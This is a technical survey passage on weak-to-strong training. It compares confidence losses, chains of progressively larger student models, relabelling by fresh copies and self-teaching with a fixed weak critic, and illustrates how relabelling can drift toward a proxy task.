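The confidence loss needs a small set of possible answers. In free text, a student may put nearly all its probability on one answer but split it among many phrasings. If it is equally likely to write "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", each phrasing gets at most a third of the probability, even though all three give the same answer. Hardening the most probable version would train the student to prefer that phrasing as well as that answer. Burns and colleagues leave complicated generative tasks to future work.

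Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning*, come a little closer, though their student's task is still classification. The student, a language model that can process video, compares two videos and picks one of five words, from "superior" to "inferior", to describe the quality of one relative to the other. Its labels come from five existing quality models and from videos that the researchers degraded on purpose. Adding a confidence loss made almost no difference on familiar kinds of video, where the correlation between the student's ranking and human ratings went from 0.858 to 0.857. But Cao and colleagues report clear gains on unfamiliar kinds, such as recordings of video games.

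A separate judgment about the whole answer, such as P(IK), avoids the problem of phrasing, but it may not carry over to new tasks. After training on ARC, P(IK) ranked a question the student could answer above one it could not 89% of the time on SciQ and 80% of the time on CosmosQA. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step math word problems, the figure was 48%, no better than chance. Training on GSM8K itself raised it to 69%, but this requires true labels, which the student is not supposed to need for that task.

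## Letting the labeller improve again: chains, relabelling and refreshed teachers

The auxiliary confidence loss leaves the supervisor's labels alone and mixes the student's predictions into them. A more direct remedy is to let the student issue the labels once it has become better than its supervisor. Researchers have tried this in three ways:

- **Chains:** the trained student labels data for a larger model, which can then label data for a still larger one.
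- **Relabelling:** the trained student labels its own training data again, and a fresh copy of the same pretrained model learns from the new labels.
- **Refreshed teachers:** the student in training is also its own teacher, but in that role it gets help from a fixed weak model, such as comments on its answers.

Each design changes whose confidence a threshold would read, and how often that confidence changes:

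| Design | Whose confidence | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen supervisor | The supervisor's | Never |
| Chain | The previous, smaller student's | Once per generation |
| Relabelling | The previous copy's | Once per round |
| Refreshed teacher | The current student's, with the weak model's help | Every epoch or update |

In a chain, the teacher is frozen while each new student trains, so FlexMatch's cutoffs would stay constant within a generation and jump at the start of the next. With relabelling, a fresh copy would begin training under the high cutoffs of its fully trained predecessor, before it had learned the task. Only a refreshed teacher comes close to meeting the assumption behind FlexMatch and FreeMatch that the labeller improves as the student trains.

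### Precedents with true labels

*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) replaced the teacher in rounds. They trained a network on ImageNet's true labels, used it to label a large collection of other photographs, and trained a larger student on both sets, which then became the next teacher. Accuracy was 87.6% after one round, 88.1% after two and 88.4% after three, compared with 85.5% for the same large network without pseudo-labels. Only the second round isolates the effect of a better teacher, because the third also doubled the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images.

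The student trained on distorted images with parts of its network randomly switched off, while the teacher labelled clean images. Without this noise, a student could minimise its loss on the pseudo-labels by copying the teacher. In a smaller, single-round test, removing the noise lowered the student's accuracy from 85.1% to 84.3%, close to the 84.0% reached with true labels alone.

The teacher improved from round to round, but the confidence cutoff did not change with it. Xie and colleagues scored all the photographs once with a separate small network and kept those with a confidence above 0.3.

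*Meta Pseudo Labels* instead updates the teacher at every step to lower the student's loss on true labels, $L_l$. Each step on the teacher's labels moves the student's weights from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla L_u(\theta)$, where $L_u$ is its loss on those labels and $\eta$ is the step size. For a small step,

$$L_l(\theta') \approx L_l(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_l(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_u(\theta)$$

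The teacher therefore learns to produce labels that push the student in the same direction as true labels would. With true labels for 10% of ImageNet, the student reached 73.89% accuracy, compared with 68.07% for UDA, which was also part of the teacher's training.

### Chains of larger models

Burns and colleagues tested chains with two models between the supervisor and the largest student. On chess puzzles, the accuracy of students taught directly by the supervisor levelled off as the gap between the models grew, but accuracy along the chain kept rising. In preliminary tests, chains brought only small gains on language tasks and none on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

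Their explanation is that PGR on chess falls as the gap widens, so several small steps recover more than one large step. On the other tasks, PGR stayed roughly level or rose with the gap. But a chain should also help when PGR is level. Suppose a supervisor has 60% accuracy, two larger models have ceilings of 70% and 80%, and every student recovers 40% of the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and its own ceiling. If the original supervisor teaches the largest model directly, that model reaches 68%. In a chain, the middle model reaches 64% and then teaches the largest, which reaches 70.4%.

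The chain would bring no gain only if the largest model's PGR in the last step fell to 0.25. This could happen because the middle model, unlike an ordinary supervisor, learned from the first supervisor's labels. Its remaining mistakes therefore include some that a pretrained model copies easily, and the next pretrained model may copy them too.

*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that chains can even do slightly worse than direct teaching. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each token. The study improved a 0.5B model by reinforcement learning, then passed its skill to larger models, either directly or through a chain of intermediate sizes. All eight chains peaked below direct teaching. The 14B student reached 76.8% through a chain and 77.7% directly, and longer chains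 ended slightly lower than shorter ones. Here the skill came from the small model's reinforcement learning, so each extra step may have lost a little of it.

### The chain with trust scores

Uzunoğlu and colleagues combined a chain with their trust scores, which predict whether each of the teacher's labels is correct. They started with Qwen3-0.6B on chess puzzles and used each trained student as the next teacher, up to Qwen3-14B. The table gives each student's accuracy in percent:

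| Training | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught by 0.6B, random labels | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, random labels | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Taught by 0.6B, trusted labels | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Taught by 8B, trusted labels | – | – | 46.1 |
| Chain, trusted labels | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| True labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

With random labels, the chain's advantage over direct teaching was 3.1 points for the 4B student but only 1.0 for the 14B student. With trusted labels, the advantage grew from 1.5 points for the 4B student to 4.1 for the 14B student. About half of the 4.1 points came from using a larger teacher, since direct teaching by an 8B model gave 46.1%. The rest came from the 8B teacher's training in the chain. A better teacher solves harder puzzles, so the trusted labels may also have covered harder positions in each generation, although the chain experiment did not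 test this.

The chain beat training on true labels by 8.2 points, but it still relied on labelled puzzles. Its first teacher trained briefly on 10,000 of them to learn to produce valid moves, and its trust scores also depend on them. The chain's 14B student trained on 50,000 puzzles in its own generation, as many as the student trained on true labels, but the chain used further puzzles to train the earlier students. The experiment covered only one task and one family of models.

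### Why each generation needs a new reliability estimate

Each new teacher needs its own trust network, because larger models have longer hidden states and the same position in the hidden state could encode something different in another model. Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose chess for the chain because it had enough data to train trust networks and students over several generations.

A cutoff on ordinary confidence is easy to reuse, but it may not select equally good labels once the student becomes the labeller. Suppose 95% of the first teacher's labels with confidence above 0.9 are correct. A student that trains on those labels as definite answers may become more confident about everything, including puzzles it cannot solve. If only 85% of its own labels above 0.9 are correct, the same cutoff raises the share of wrong labels among those kept from 5% to 15%.

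The mistakes also change when the student becomes the teacher. If the wrong labels that passed the first filter follow a pattern, the student may learn it and repeat it confidently. The data used to fit an estimate to the first teacher includes no examples of the new teacher making this mistake, so only a comparison with true labels is likely to reveal it.

As the chain grows, these checks need wider safety margins and more labelled data. If the bound that Uzunoğlu and colleagues use to set a cutoff has a 10% chance of failing in each generation, the chance of at least one failure over four generations could be as high as 40%. Holding the total at 10% would mean limiting the chance of failure to 2.5% per generation, which raises the safety margin for 474 selected puzzles from 4.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Each generation would also need a fresh labelled sample, because the old one was used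 to help choose the labels the new teacher trained on.

### Relabelling for a fresh copy

EleutherAI tried relabelling with Llama 3 8B, which had learned from a much smaller supervisor. They used the trained student to relabel its training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process. They reasoned that this should limit the damage from copying, because if the student is more accurate than its supervisor, even a copy that imitated the new labels perfectly would do no worse than the student. But two rounds brought no consistent improvement across the datasets.

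Li and Cai's theory, in which linear students filter out errors they cannot represent, suggests why. A fresh copy can represent everything its predecessor learned, so it has nothing left to filter out. The same limitation may apply in part to large networks that update all their weights, although they are not linear students. A larger or different model might at least represent the task differently.

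EleutherAI also trained students on the predictions of the simple classifiers it had used to filter weak labels. On many datasets, these students did worse than students trained with the ordinary weak-to-strong method, though they occasionally did better.

Relabelling may work better when something outside the student decides which labels to change. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) starts with unreliable written answers and has a model trained on them write alternatives. A weak judge compares the old and new answers and chooses which one stays in the dataset. The model then trains again from scratch. With both simulated judges and people working under time pressure, this worked better than direct preference optimisation, which trains the existing model on the comparisons. The method does not use any model's confidence to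 choose replacements, so overconfidence in the student does not by itself let a bad answer in.

### Relabelling only what the filter discards

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* combines a frozen supervisor's confidence with relabelling:

1. The weak model answers each mathematics question ten times, with written reasoning. Its confidence is the share of attempts that give its most common answer.
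2. A cutoff keeps the questions with consistent answers, and the strong model trains on them.
3. The trained student answers the discarded questions ten times each, and a second cutoff keeps its consistent answers.
4. The original pretrained strong model trains on both sets of answers.

The method therefore uses the weak model's confidence once and the trained student's confidence once. The first filter removes many difficult questions. Stricter filtering lowered average difficulty from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale and reduced the share of counting and probability questions from 10.79% to 4.31%.

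The study used Llama 3 8B to supervise Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B to supervise DeepSeek 67B. The problems in MATH are harder than those in GSM8K. The table gives the best accuracy in percent at each stage:

| Student and task | All weak labels | Filtered labels | Plus student's answers | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 75.20 | 80.28 | 81.50 | – |
| Llama, MATH | 27.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | – |
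| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 62.39 | 71.11 | 72.94 | 73.77 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 16.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 22.4 |

Most of the improvement came from filtering the weak labels, and relabelling with the student's answers added 0.6 to 1.8 points. The MATH scores come from only 500 questions, so relabelling produced just three or four more correct answers there. These results are also the best from several combinations of cutoffs.

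A test on 5,000 MATH questions gives stronger evidence. With a strict first filter, the DeepSeek student scored 16.84%. Adding the student's own answers to the discarded questions raised the score to as much as 20.50%. Relabelling appears most useful when the first filter has removed too many questions.

In three of the four settings, the final student also outperformed one trained on true labels. But both supervisors were chat models that their developers had trained extensively, so the students may have learned more from their written solutions than they would have from those of a supervisor trained only on the task.

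On GSM8K, adding all of the Llama student's answers without the second cutoff lowered accuracy in three of four tests and made no difference in the fourth. With the cutoff, accuracy rose in all four, by 0.68 to 1.90 points. A student that is better than its supervisor overall can still give poor labels for the questions its supervisor found hardest.

The third round, in which the improved student answered the remaining discarded questions, depended even more on the cutoff. Of the three cutoffs tried on each task, only one beat the second round. On GSM8K that cutoff required all ten answers to agree, while on MATH it required only three. A user without true labels would not have known which cutoff to choose.

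### A refreshed teacher with a fixed critic

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) renew the teacher more often. In each epoch, the current strong model answers the training questions and a fixed weak model criticises its answers. A critique might point out a missing condition or suggest checking a boundary case, without solving the problem. The strong model then revises each answer, and the method keeps the critique if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.

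The same strong model then serves as both teacher and student. As the teacher it sees the critique, and as the student it does not. For a question $x$, a critique $f$ and an answer whose earlier tokens are $y_{<t}$, the loss is

$$L = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi(\cdot\mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's distribution over the next token, and each update treats the teacher's distribution as fixed. If a critique doesn't change the model's predictions, the loss is zero and the student learns nothing from it. Otherwise, the student learns to answer as it would have if it had been given the critique.

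A confidence threshold on this teacher would follow the student closely, because the two share their weights. But a persuasive, mistaken critique could raise the teacher's confidence in a wrong answer. When Jin and colleagues used critiques without any training, deliberately choosing harmful ones could cancel the benefit. On a set of difficult science questions, Phi-4 solved 83.84% at least once in 16 attempts without critiques, 90.40% with ordinary critiques and 83.33% with harmful ones.

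Accuracy improved with training, but the gains fluctuated. On an instruction-following test, Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.60% to 68.09% after eight updates, fell to 64.83% after 14 and reached 68.74% after 24. On science questions, Qwen3-4B rose from 38.22% to 42.67% after six epochs but fell to 39.26% after ten. The science validation set had only 121 questions, and the highest scores are the best of many checkpoints. The training results compare each model only with its own starting point, so they do not show how much the critiques contributed.

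The filter also has to check whether the revised answer is correct. For the science questions, this requires the correct answers, which weak-to-strong training normally assumes are unavailable. Where such a check exists, reinforcement learning can use it to train the student without a weak model. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, applying reinforcement learning directly to the larger student worked better than any of the methods that used a weak teacher.

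### Drift towards what comes naturally to the student

A student that generates its own labels can correct its supervisor's mistakes, but it can also replace the intended task with a similar one it learned in pretraining. EleutherAI warns that, after many rounds of relabelling, a student might settle on whatever function is most salient to it, even one unrelated to the original task. Their experiment stopped after two rounds and did not test this.

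Suppose the task is to decide whether a film review recommends the film, but the student is more inclined to judge whether its tone is positive. The two answers agree for 90% of reviews. The other 10% include affectionate reviews of films that the critic tells readers to skip. The supervisor labels 80% of each group correctly, and in every round the student changes half of the labels that disagree with the tone:

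| Labels | Correct where tone and recommendation agree | Correct where they differ | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| After round 1 | 90% | 40% | 85% |
| After round 2 | 95% | 20% | 87.5% |
| After round 3 | 97.5% | 10% | 88.75% |

Overall accuracy rises in every round, even as the student loses the distinction that defines the task. Its labels also become more consistent, so a threshold on its confidence would accept more of them. If tone and recommendation differed for 30% of reviews, accuracy would fall towards 70%, below the supervisor's, but the student's confidence could be much the same as before.

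Keeping some of the original supervision can slow this drift. The two-stage mathematics method trains the final student on the weak model's consistent answers as well as the student's. But the student's answers cover exactly the questions on which the weak model was uncertain, so the weak labels offer little protection on those questions. A fixed critic is similarly limited, because it can flag only the mistakes it detects.

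Methods with true labels have a stronger safeguard. Xie and colleagues included true labels in every round, so each new student had to fit both those and its teacher's labels. *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses true labels when teaching goes the other way, with a small, frozen image classifier helping to refine its stronger teacher. To reduce the risk of the small model's errors spreading to the teacher, they slightly alter each image so that the small model's prediction moves towards the true label, and then train the teacher on that prediction.

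A small set of true labels can also detect drift, but only if it contains enough of the examples that drift causes to be mislabelled. In a random sample of 200 film reviews, tone and recommendation would differ in about 20. Correct labels among those 20 would fall from 16 to 2 over the three rounds, while correct labels in the whole sample would rise from 160 to about 178. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that relabelling was working. To see the problem, they would have to suspect that the student was labelling by tone and check those 20 reviews separately.
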